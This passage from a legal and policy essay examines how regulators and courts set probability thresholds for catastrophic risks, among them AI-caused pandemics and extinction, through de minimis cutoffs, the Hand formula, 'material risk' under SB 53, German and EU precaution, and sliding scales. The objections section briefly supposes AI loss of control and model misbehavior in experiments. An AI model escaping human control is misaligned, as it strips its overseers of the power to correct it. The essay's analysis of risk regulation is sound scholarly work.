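| Largest number with a real chance of occurring | About 400 | 330 million |

A cutoff on personal risk treats the two alike, and used alone, it is doubtful even for the pollutant. At the $7 million per life mentioned earlier, a one-in-a-million risk costs each person $7, which most people would not bother about, but it costs the country $2.3 billion a year. EPA therefore also counted the expected cases. Its one-in-a-million goal seemed sensible for factories because the agency looked mostly at people living within 50 kilometers of them, and a risk that low would be expected to harm almost nobody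 in such a small population.

The cutoff has even less support for the shared event. The comparisons with peanuts and Denver show that a person will accept a tiny risk to himself in return for something he wants, not that a country would accept the same chance of losing everyone. Someone who smokes, or would willingly die for a cause, has not agreed to a gamble in which his children and neighbors die too.

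Experience is also a much better guide to the risk from the pollutant than to the risk from the shared event. If the pollutant's true risk were a thousand times higher, it would cause 330,000 deaths a year instead of 330, and people would notice. But if the yearly chance of the shared event were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million, there would still be a 95 percent chance of seeing no deaths in fifty years. A regulator who wrongly exempted the event would probably not find out until it happened.

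Someone who cares only about expected deaths can reply that the two cases are equally bad and that a government should spend the same on each. This view is coherent, and it avoids paying extra for disasters merely because they are dramatic. But it doesn't support the cutoff, because a risk expected to kill 330 people a year is not negligible in either case.

A legislature might instead apply the one-in-a-million threshold to the probability of the event. That rule would cover the pollutant, since some deaths are certain, and the shared event would fall right at the threshold. The agencies' experience with personal risks is little help in judging whether one in a million is a sensible threshold for events.

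### The philosophical defense

Some philosophers defend ignoring small probabilities because of a problem with maximizing expected value, the usual theory of rational choice. A vast enough outcome can dominate the calculation, however unlikely it is. The St. Petersburg game is the classic example. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss, and it doubles with each further toss. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4, and so on), so the total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play.

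Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that players should disregard very unlikely prizes. Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, which argues that people who maximize expected value can have a high probability of ending up needlessly poor because they chase such prizes. The paper therefore recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Nicholas Smith had defended a similar view in 2014, arguing that no practical activity can demand infinite precision. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* calls the strategy Nicolausian discounting, after Bernoulli.

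Some versions of this argument are milder. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) holds that a person may take a long shot at an enormous benefit, such as a 1 in 10^30 chance, but has no duty to. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues only that the limits of what people can know sometimes give them good reasons to round a very low probability down to zero.

These arguments are about much smaller probabilities than those in safety law. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses probabilities of around 1 in 10^20. One in a million is 100 trillion times larger. A person can ignore every 1 in 10^20 chance and still think it reckless to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of losing a country, let alone a 1 in 10,000 chance. The philosophical defense helps most against Pascal's mugging, where a stranger promises or threatens something absurdly large and relies on the listener to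 multiply its size by its tiny probability.

#### Every alternative has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years but works with probability 0.999. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1 percent, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability below 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

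They prove that any theory for comparing such gambles has to accept one of three unattractive results:

- It is *reckless*: it will give up any sure benefit for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one.
- It is *timid*: at some point it lets a person refuse an increase in the prize, however enormous, to avoid a tiny drop in probability.
- It is *non-transitive*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

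A probability floor is timid. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million and otherwise maximizes expected years of life would take the first 13,808 trades and refuse the next. By then, they would already have exchanged a guaranteed year of life for about a one-in-a-million chance of a longer one.

The result looks worse when the outcomes are harms. A regulator who ignores risks below the same floor and otherwise counts expected deaths would rather accept a 0.9 in a million chance of 8 billion deaths than a 1.1 in a million chance of one death. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about bad outcomes, because additional years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they add up.

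However, they do not think recklessness is a comfortable alternative. A reckless theory also prefers the slightest chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit, however large and certain. Showing that a floor has strange consequences is therefore not enough to reject it, because the alternatives have them too. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) concludes from the paradox that people may set formal decision theory aside when the values are huge, as they have done for most of history. This is reasonable advice for a person, but it is harder for an agency to follow because an agency has to give reasons and treat similar cases alike.

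### Grouping and adding up

A more practical objection is an extreme case of the earlier problem of dividing a hazard into parts. If a terrorist will certainly release one of two million equally likely variants of a virus, a regulator who applies a one-in-a-million floor to each variant will ignore them all, even though an attack is certain.

The obvious remedy is to group the variants together, but it is unclear how far the grouping should go. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise procedure either brings back the long shots that the floor was meant to remove or produces circular preferences, even if the floor varies with the context. One such procedure, tail discounting, ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at each end, up to the permitted probability.

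The objection is serious for a theory of rationality, which has to cover every possible gamble, but less so for a statute. A legislature can decide that all biological attacks count as one risk, accept that the line is partly arbitrary, and correct it later. The NRC's rule against judging activities in a "piecemeal fashion" did roughly this for radiation.

Small risks can also add up over time. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined nuclear engineers who ignored every chance of one in a million or less. They would ignore a one-in-a-million daily chance of catastrophic failure in each component of a reactor, even though a reactor with 1,000 such components would have about a 31 percent chance of a catastrophe within a year. Parfit concluded that people should not ignore a tiny chance if it affects very many people or if they take it very many times.

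Whether the sum is worrying depends on how many risks there are. It would take about 40 million dyes like Orange No. 17 to reach a hundredth of the smoker's risk, and nobody uses that many. The risks of car trips do add up to a worrying total, though the chance of dying on any one trip is minute. Some philosophers cite seat belts as proof that people do act on such minute chances. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that a seat belt protects against the much larger overall risk of driving, and that guarding against that risk does not justify unlimited sacrifices for one-in-a-million odds. This is a good reply, but it depends on adding the trips together.

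### Where estimates of AI risk fall

Human extinction caused by AI would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals its probability, and the agencies' cutoffs are easy to apply. A 1 percent chance of extinction within a lifetime is 100 times EPA's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 times its goal of one in a million. Many of the published estimates examined in a later section are at least a few tenths of a percent, far above both. Someone who thinks the idea is science fiction may put the chance below one in a million, but under the de minimis doctrine, whoever wanted the exemption would have to show that the chance is that low.

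In Scenario C, the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 100 million deaths, each person's risk over 70 years would be about 1 in 11,400 if the victims were spread at random across the world. That is slightly below EPA's benchmark but 88 times its goal. EPA also considered how many people would suffer, so it would hardly have judged this scenario by individual risk alone.

A one-in-a-million floor on personal risk gives absurd results for smaller disasters, as OSHA's benchmark did. It would exclude an AI-assisted attack that was certain to kill 51 Americans sometime in the next 70 years, because each American's risk would be only about 1 in 6.5 million.

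Risk estimates are most likely to fall below a floor on the probability of the event itself when they cover only a small slice of AI use. If a model had a 1 in 10 trillion chance of causing a catastrophe in any single exchange, no regulator would worry about one exchange. But with a billion exchanges a day, the chance would be about 3.6 percent a year. Even if a de minimis floor applied to the total risk over a stated period, the argument that the law should ignore trifles supports a floor of around one in a million or lower. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a mass killing is not a trifle, so the argument can't justify excluding it.

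## The case for accepting a lower probability when the harm is greater

American and German courts have long accepted a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, and engineers do the same when they set limits for reactors and aircraft. A legislature that followed them could set a lower probability floor for a disaster that kills 100 million people than for one that kills 60. Most of the courts reached this rule by interpreting ordinary words such as "endanger", "material" and "danger", so some AI laws might already allow the same approach.

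### Leaded gasoline and the word "endanger"

The leading American case was about lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act let EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". EPA found that lead from car exhausts presented "a significant risk of harm", particularly to city children, and ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of gasoline to half a gram per gallon over five years. Harm was hard to prove because people also take in lead from food and old paint, and nobody can tell the source of the lead in a person's blood. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that something endangers the public only if harm is "probable", and a dictionary definition supported that reading.

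In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), five of the nine judges rejected this argument. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that danger consists of "reciprocal elements of risk and harm, or probability and severity", and has no fixed probability. A small chance of a great harm can therefore endanger the public, as can a large chance of a smaller harm.

Wright relied on *Reserve Mining*, a 1975 case about a company that dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. Only an unproved medical theory suggested that swallowing the fibers caused cancer, but another appeals court had held that the waste endangered health. Wright concluded that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Taken literally, this is the sliding scale from the first section with α = 1, so a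 harm ten times as great needs only a tenth of the probability. But no judge supplied the constant *k*, so the rule can't be used to calculate the probability required for a particular harm.

The remedies were milder where the danger was less certain. The mining company had to stop dumping within "a reasonable time" instead of at once, and EPA phased lead down without banning it.

Ethyl also argued that communities know from experience what plagues and hurricanes do, whereas nobody had seen a disaster caused by lead from exhausts. Wright replied that this is true of any new threat and does not make it harmless. The same reply would apply to an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI.

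Wright wrote in a footnote that the principle "must be confined to reasonable limits", and mentioned a reactor disaster so improbable that officials could deal with it briefly in an environmental study, despite its "horrible consequences". Legislators can also demand more certainty by writing "clearly endanger" or "imminent and substantial endangerment" into a statute. Even the last phrase was still open to interpretation. Trilling (1981) counted 59 federal lawsuits that invoked it against hazardous waste, and drew on *Ethyl* and *Reserve Mining* to discuss whether potential harm was enough.

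The main dissent concluded that the court should strike down the lead rule even if EPA had read the statute correctly. It accused EPA of choosing among studies without explaining why, and said it was speculative that toddlers swallowed street dust containing lead from exhaust. The following year Congress sided with the majority and changed the statute's wording to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

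### The Hand formula

Negligence law adds the cost of precautions to the comparison. In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, drifted against a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was careless if the burden of keeping someone aboard (*B*) was less than the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss (*L*):

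*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a barge and its cargo are worth $100,000 and have a 1 percent chance of sinking on a busy day, so the expected loss is $1,000. The owner would be careless to skip a $300 precaution that would prevent the accident, but not a $2,000 one. If the precaution only halved the chance of an accident, it would be worth up to $500.

The formula sets no minimum probability. Scenario C is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 100 million deaths. If each life is valued at $7 million, the expected loss is $70 billion a year. At Posner's deliberately low value of $50,000 per life, it is still $500 million. Even at that lower value, a safeguard that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth up to $50 million a year, so a developer could hardly refuse to spend $10 million on one on the ground that the catastrophe was unlikely.

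Hand doubted that anyone could estimate these quantities reliably, and courts mostly use the formula as a way of reasoning. Liability under the formula is also a weak deterrent, since no company could pay for 100 million deaths. The formula is therefore more useful to a legislature that wants to set in advance how much care a developer owes, which is roughly what California's vetoed "unreasonable risk" test would have done.

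### What "material" means elsewhere

Under securities law, a company must not mislead investors about a "material" fact. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a manufacturer that had publicly denied being in merger talks three times. The eventual buyer had been in contact with the manufacturer since 1976, and in December 1978 the manufacturer's board accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued, claiming that the false statements had kept the share price down. The justices had to decide when merger talks that might well fail become material.

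The company wanted a fixed rule that talks were immaterial until the two sides agreed in principle on the price and structure of the deal. All six U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part rejected that rule and held that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its magnitude for the company. A small company ceases to exist when another firm buys it out, so talks about its sale can be material at an early stage, even though most talks at that stage probably fail. The Court accepted that a fixed rule is easier to follow, but said that ease of application alone does not justify ignoring the purpose of the law.

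Medical law provides a closer parallel because it applies the word "material" to risks. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had not warned a patient that a back operation carried about a 1 percent risk of paralysis. The court held that doctors must disclose material risks, and that a risk's importance depends on how often the injury occurs and how severe it is. Even a very small chance of death can be material. In *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), California's highest court required doctors to disclose a danger of death or serious harm, but not to discuss minor risks that everyone knows are rare.

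### Could "material risk" in SB 53 mean the same?

These cases support reading California's SB 53 to let a greater harm make up for a lower probability. When legislators use an established legal word, courts usually give it its established meaning. SB 53 also resembles securities and medical consent law, since it mostly requires companies to assess dangers and disclose them. Its minimum harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a fixed probability floor would set the same minimum probability for 51 deaths as for 8 billion, a disaster more than 150 million times as large.

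There are several arguments on the other side:

- An investor decides whether to trade and a patient decides whether to have an operation, so a court can ask what would matter to that person. SB 53 does not identify anyone whose decision the risk has to matter to.
- The same definition speaks of a model that would "materially contribute" to a harm. There the word describes the size of a contribution and involves no weighing of probability against severity.
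- The definition already has a number for severity, so a court that weighed severity again under "material" would count it twice.
- In the benzene case, Justice Marshall took a "material risk" requirement to be a floor on probability.
- A company that faces penalties of up to $1 million should be able to tell what the law requires.

The double-counting argument is weak, because a minimum severity only settles which harms are large enough to consider. The wording of "materially contribute" is a stronger objection, and the sentence as a whole still reads more naturally as a conjunctive test. But the medical cases make the balancing reading more plausible than the grammar alone suggests, because they interpret the phrase "material risk" itself and one of them comes from California. A developer that left a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic out of its safety plan because of the word "material"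 would be taking a real legal risk. A court that chose the balancing reading would still have to decide how low a probability could count, and medical cases from outside California differ on this. In *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), Australia's highest court held that a surgeon should have warned a patient of a 1 in 14,000 risk of a complication that could blind her one good eye. In *Pauscher v. Iowa Methodist Medical Center* (1987), Iowa's highest court held that a risk of death of about 1 in 100,000 was not material. Each risk threatened only one patient, so a court that weighed severity could accept a lower probability for a pandemic.

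### The German rule and its lower limit

German police may act against a "danger", and Marburger (1981) explains that this concept combines the probability of a harm with its possible extent. In exceptional cases, even a remote possibility of harm can be enough.

The Federal Constitutional Court applied this idea in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), which concerned a planned fast breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium. The owner of a farm less than a mile away wanted the license revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a license only if the operator took every precaution necessary in light of existing science and technology. The judges said that the accident probability officials accept must be as low as possible, and lower as the possible consequences become more serious.

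The judges nevertheless upheld the licensing law. Officials could license a reactor without absolute certainty that no accident would happen, because a law that demanded such certainty would forbid nearly all technology. Citizens have to live with the "residual risk", the uncertainty that remains beyond the limits of practical reason. The German scale therefore has a lower limit on the probability that matters, although the judges did not give it a number.

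The farmer's case also raised the complaint that the Act was too vague. The Federal Constitutional Court answered that rigid safety rules, even if possible, would be "regression at the expense of safety", because officials could not adapt them to new knowledge. If new evidence made the feared dangers more probable, the legislature would have a duty to act again.

A later decision clarified the lower limit. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, police in one German state collected about 5.2 million records, mostly to find young Muslim men who might be hidden terrorists. Computer checks produced 11,004 matches. The state's search was part of a nationwide one that found no terrorists. Humanistische Union's *Bundesverfassungsgericht und Rasterfahndung nach 30 Jahren zurück in die Büchse* reports that the lower courts had allowed the search because an attack would do so much harm that proof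 of its probability hardly mattered.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006) set their rulings aside. It accepted that a greater harm lowers the probability required, but held that officials always need a sufficient probability, however much is at stake. It also held that specific facts must support that probability, and that a general fear of terrorism was not enough.

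The order also made the required probability depend on how severely the state interferes with people's rights. Searching the records of millions of people who had done nothing suspicious required a specific danger, while a milder measure might require less. A similar scale would make sense for AI, although a company's interest in releasing a product is not the same as a student's privacy. A duty to test whether a model can help with pathogens could apply at a much lower probability of harm than a ban on releasing it.

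### Nuclear accidents in environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but it doesn't stop agencies from approving harmful ones. It therefore raises much the same question as the state AI laws: when is a disaster too unlikely to require study?

Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) describes how two appeals courts disagreed about whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to study the risk of terrorist attacks on nuclear plants. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the NRC had refused to study an attack on a storage site for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, partly because it considered attacks too remote from its licensing decision and partly because nobody could calculate their probability. The Ninth Circuit found the refusal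 unreasonable because the NRC was thoroughly reviewing its security rules in response to the same threat, and because it could study how an attack might happen and its effects without knowing the exact odds.

In 2009 the Third Circuit reached the opposite result in a case about renewing a New Jersey plant's license for another twenty years. It held that the effects of an attack were too speculative and remote for the renewal to count as their cause. Legal Planet called this part of the ruling troubling because the judges had not considered the purposes of NEPA.

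The residents' victory in California was modest. The NRC studied the danger, concluded that it was not significant, and won when the residents sued again.

*New York v. NRC* (2012) gave the clearest rule. The NRC had decided that plants could safely store used fuel for 60 years after their licenses expired. It had dismissed fires in the storage pools as very unlikely, without examining what a fire would do. The D.C. Circuit held that an agency may skip the consequences only if the harm is so remote and speculative that its probability is effectively zero. Otherwise, the agency must consider probability and consequences together before it can find the risk insignificant. Scenario C, at 1 in 10,000 a year, would clearly require a study of the consequences.

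#### What changed in 2025

For almost forty years, federal regulations supported this approach by defining "reasonably foreseeable" effects to include catastrophic ones "even if their probability of occurrence is low", provided that the analysis had credible scientific support and did not rest on pure conjecture. Congress added the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" to NEPA in 2023 but left out this explanation. In 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew all its NEPA regulations, including the one that explained the phrase. Agencies now follow their own procedures, and challengers can no longer cite a government-wide rule that an unlikely catastrophe counts as foreseeable.

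In May 2025 the Supreme Court also made such challenges harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The justices held that the regulator did not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as the drilling and refining the railway might encourage, and that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable choices about the scope of a study.

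Neither change overruled *New York v. NRC*. The railway case was not about low probabilities, and an accident in a plant's own fuel pool is not a separate project. But a court today would probably be less willing to reject an agency's view that a danger is too remote. An agency could also use the Supreme Court's reasoning to argue that a terrorist's decision breaks the causal link between a license and an attack. The withdrawn regulation is still a useful model for AI legislation because one sentence of it makes clear that "foreseeable" does not mean "likely".

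### How engineers draw the line

Engineers who study large accidents often plot, for each number of deaths *n*, the total yearly frequency of accidents that would kill at least *n* people. Both axes are usually logarithmic, so a frequency limit of the form *k* / *n*^α is a straight line, and a larger α makes it steeper.

Suppose a chemical plant could have an accident that kills 10 people once in 2,000 years, one that kills 100 once in 50,000 years, and one that kills 1,000 once in 1 million years. The table compares the plant with the British and Dutch lines from the first section.

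| Deaths | Plant's yearly frequency of at least this many | British limit (α = 1) | Dutch limit (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,919 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 47,619 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

At every death toll, the plant's risk is within the British line but above the Dutch one, by a factor of 52 at 10 deaths and 1,000 at 1,000 deaths. The plant also meets Britain's separate criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people, which allows one every 5,000 years. Such accidents would happen at the plant about once every 47,600 years.

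Because the curve adds the frequencies together, an operator can't get below the line by splitting one type of accident into twenty rarer ones.

Nuclear regulators set limits at fewer levels of harm. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, US operators have to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. The limit for a large release is a hundred times stricter, which would be risk-neutral if a release did 100 times as much harm as core damage alone, and risk-averse if it did only 10 times as much. Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numbers and requires operators to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. This is close to Hand's reasoning but gives more weight to safety.

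Aviation authorities set lower probability limits for more severe failures. For large airliners, a "major" failure, which noticeably reduces safety, should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure and once in a billion for a "catastrophic" one, which would usually destroy the aircraft and kill many people. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

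Aviation authorities derived the one-in-a-billion figure by dividing a total risk among possible failures. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of these accidents caused by failures in the aircraft's systems. The authorities wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, which left one in a billion hours for each. An AI regulator could likewise decide how much catastrophic risk to accept from all frontier models together and then give each model a share. However, the aviation scale stops at its top band, so an airliner with 500 seats has the same limit as one with 50.

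### A sliding scale for scenario C

A legislature could keep the 1 percent floor for a disaster that kills 50 people and lower it for larger ones:

*p* ≥ 1% × (50 / *n*)^α, for *n* of at least 50

This is the earlier formula, *p* ≥ *k* / *n*^α, with *k* set so that the threshold is 1 percent at 50 deaths. When α is 0, it is the conjunctive test from the first section. The table shows the yearly probability that three of the scenarios would need to meet the threshold.

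| Scenario | Deaths | Actual probability | Needed, α = 0 | Needed, α = 0.5 | Needed, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 500 | 2% | 1% | 1 in 316 | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 141,000 | 1 in 200 million |
| D | 8 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1% | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 16 billion |

When α is 1, scenario C exceeds the required probability by a factor of 20,000. It passes with any α above about 0.32. At that value, the required probability falls by a little more than half each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. So a legislator can think that 100 million deaths justify far less than a proportional reduction in the required probability and still want the law to cover C. Scenario D passes only if α is above about 0.85.

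The scale also reduces the problem of risks spread across many models. If 20 models contributed equally to the risk of scenario C, each would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing it. That is still a thousand times the probability the law would require with α at 1, but slightly less than it would require with α at 0.5. A scale with a low α would therefore need a rule for adding up risks across models.

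### Objections

A sliding scale needs a probability just as much as a fixed floor does, and nobody has a reliable one for AI catastrophes, but a very rough estimate is often enough. If some experts put the yearly chance of scenario C at 1 in 1,000 and others at 1 in 10 million, all of their estimates are above the 1 in 200 million that the law would require with α at 1. Their disagreement would matter with α at 0.5, because the required 1 in 141,000 lies between their estimates. The scale also doesn't help a court that thinks it must choose the more probable of two theories, one of which puts the risk at zero. If nobody can give even a rough figure, acting needs some other justification, which the next section considers.

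A more troubling objection is that the scale could cover any disaster someone can imagine. With α at 1, an event that would kill everyone counts if its yearly probability is at least 1 in 16 billion, and hardly anyone could prove that a strange scenario is less likely than that. Extending the Dutch line to 100 million deaths would give a threshold of 1 in 10 quintillion, which has no practical meaning.

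A legislature could end the scale at a fixed minimum probability, such as one in a million a year. Scenario C would still qualify, but D would not. Any such cutoff produces odd results for risks close to it, as the section on very small risks explained, but a minimum this low would do so in far fewer cases than a 1 percent floor does.

The law could also demand evidence, as the German judges and the withdrawn NEPA regulation did. This is a better defense against invented disasters, because someone who makes up a scenario can't supply facts to support it, however many victims he adds. Tests showing that a model helps novices make a pathogen would be specific facts. Evidence for a loss of control is harder to judge, since a model's misbehavior in an experiment may not carry over to the outside world. If the law demanded facts as specific as evidence of an attack already in preparation, it would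 exclude much of what worries AI researchers.

Companies object that balancing leaves them unsure what the law requires. If they face penalties for omissions, they may report every remote danger, making the important ones hard to find. The Supreme Court had a similar worry about burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". But this uncertainty comes more from vague words than from the sliding scale. "Material" is unclear on either reading, while a published formula or a table like the one for airliners is as definite as a fixed minimum probability.

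A sliding scale would require a company to estimate how many people a disaster could kill, while a conjunctive test only requires it to decide whether the number could exceed 50. Severity bands would make the estimate easier, since the company would only have to tell thousands of deaths from millions. In New York, the office that can make rules under the state's AI law could try to publish a table of these bands without a new statute, although a company might challenge the office's reading of "material" in court.

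## The case for acting without a probability estimate

A regulator who can't even roughly estimate the probability of a catastrophe can't use a sliding scale, and under the benzene decision might have to wait for better evidence. The precautionary principle is the main argument for acting anyway. In its best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty about serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. But it doesn't establish what a government should do, or which of the many imaginable disasters deserve its attention.

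### Precaution in European law

The EU's treaties prescribe precaution in environmental policy without defining it, so officials and judges have had to work out its limits. Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and have scientists evaluate the risk as fully as they can. They may rely on the principle only if the evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain to determine. In that case, the lack of a "quantitative evaluation of the probability" should not justify inaction. Officials should also consider the views of credible scientists who are in the minority.

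This guidance would help with the two theories about scenario C, the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 100 million deaths. A court that had to choose the more likely theory would find no risk, but an EU official could act on the other theory if reputable scientists held it.

The European Commission also cited a World Trade Organization dispute over growth hormones. The panel that first heard the case read the trade rules as requiring a numerical assessment showing a minimum level of risk. The organization's Appellate Body disagreed, so at least in food safety, a country can defend a measure under trade law without showing that the risk exceeds a minimum probability.

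The response must be proportionate. It can be as mild as funding research or warning the public, and a total ban can be excessive, though it is sometimes the only possible response. Officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, giving health more weight than money. They may keep a measure in place while the science remains inconclusive and the risk seems too high, but they must review it as evidence comes in.

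Precaution shifts the burden of proof to companies only in some cases. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must prove their products are safe before selling them. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's official legal website, consumers must prove the danger. Officials may reverse this burden case by case, but not for all products.

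#### The antibiotics case

In December 1998 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant to the drugs and pass the resistance to people. Nobody had proved that this happened. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of the drugs, virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban.

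Pfizer had considerable scientific support. As Segnana recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), the EU's committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the concern. The committee thought a full assessment had to wait for quantitative evidence of how much resistance spread from livestock. Danish doctors were not yet using the related human drugs. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as evidence that resistance could spread, but the committee said it added nothing new.

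In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the judges upheld the ban. They ruled that the Council could act before anyone had proved how real or serious the danger was. They also ruled that it could depart from the committee's advice if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. They stressed that resistance is almost impossible to reverse.

The judges also agreed with Pfizer, which had accused the Council of pursuing "zero risk", that authorities can't use that standard. Nor can authorities act on a purely hypothetical risk or on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". Risk entails some probability that the harm will occur, according to the court's press release, which Times Higher Education reproduced in *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The authorities themselves decide how much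 probability and severity is too much.

EU law therefore keeps probability in the definition of risk but doesn't require anyone to measure it precisely or prove it conclusively. For AI, the rat study may be the most useful part of the case. It concerned one step in a feared chain of events, and the judges let the Council rely on such evidence because the final harm would be grave and lasting. Experiments on AI models can provide similar evidence about one step towards a disaster. But the judges deferred heavily to the Council and looked only for obvious errors. The decision shows that European authorities may act on such evidence, but the Council could probably also have chosen to leave virginiamycin on the market.

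### Choosing the least bad worst case

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) defends a narrower rule, that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. It gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. And in some situations nobody can assign probabilities at all. Only the third reason requires a rule other than an ordinary expected-harm test, because the first two are reasons to correct human judgment and are compatible with that test.

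Economists call the third situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. One rule for it is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, while option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B looks wiser.

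The example works because B costs so little. John Rawls, whose theory of justice made maximin famous, thought the rule made most sense when three conditions held together:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The other options could turn out unacceptably badly.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which excludes invented disasters. But Sunstein points out that calling a threat unrealistic already assigns it a very low probability. Even this rule therefore has a vague minimum probability.

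The second condition is the hardest to meet for AI. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst case would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Maximin gives those gains no weight. Suppose a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin would require banning it to avoid a loss that a large country would hardly notice. A society facing a thousand potential catastrophes of unknown probability could also spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for serious harms that were 90 percent likely.

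Before using maximin, Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and how much a society would lose by avoiding it. A regulator can often answer both questions without any probabilities. No simple rule works in the hardest cases. But if the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, including for AI, even if they later prove excessive.

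Complete ignorance is rare, though, and a regulator who knows only a range can use break-even analysis. Suppose a precaution costing $1 billion a year would remove the whole risk in scenario C. At $7 million a life, the deaths would be a loss of $700 trillion, so the precaution pays for itself if the yearly chance is above 1 in 700,000. A regulator who knew only that the chance was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 could require the precaution without choosing a figure.

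### When precaution forbids every option

Some versions of the precautionary principle go much further than the Rio Declaration. In the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, a group of environmentalists called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and said the activity's proponents should bear the burden of proof. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts weak versions but argues that strong ones give no guidance, because they forbid every course of action, including doing nothing.

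Precautions carry risks too. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict testing of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from them. The cost of a rule can also lead to deaths, because it makes people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. A proposal to tighten the US limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. Economists have estimated that every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, though others dispute this. On those figures, the arsenic rule could have caused between 4 and almost 30 deaths a year. Someone who had to avoid any possible threat to health could therefore neither adopt the rule nor reject it.

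Maximin can fail in the same way for AI. The worst outcome of building very powerful AI may be human extinction. But the worst outcome of forgoing it may also be extinction, from a pandemic that AI could have helped stop. If the two worst cases are equally bad, maximin gives no reason to prefer either option, and a regulator has to ask which worst case is more likely.

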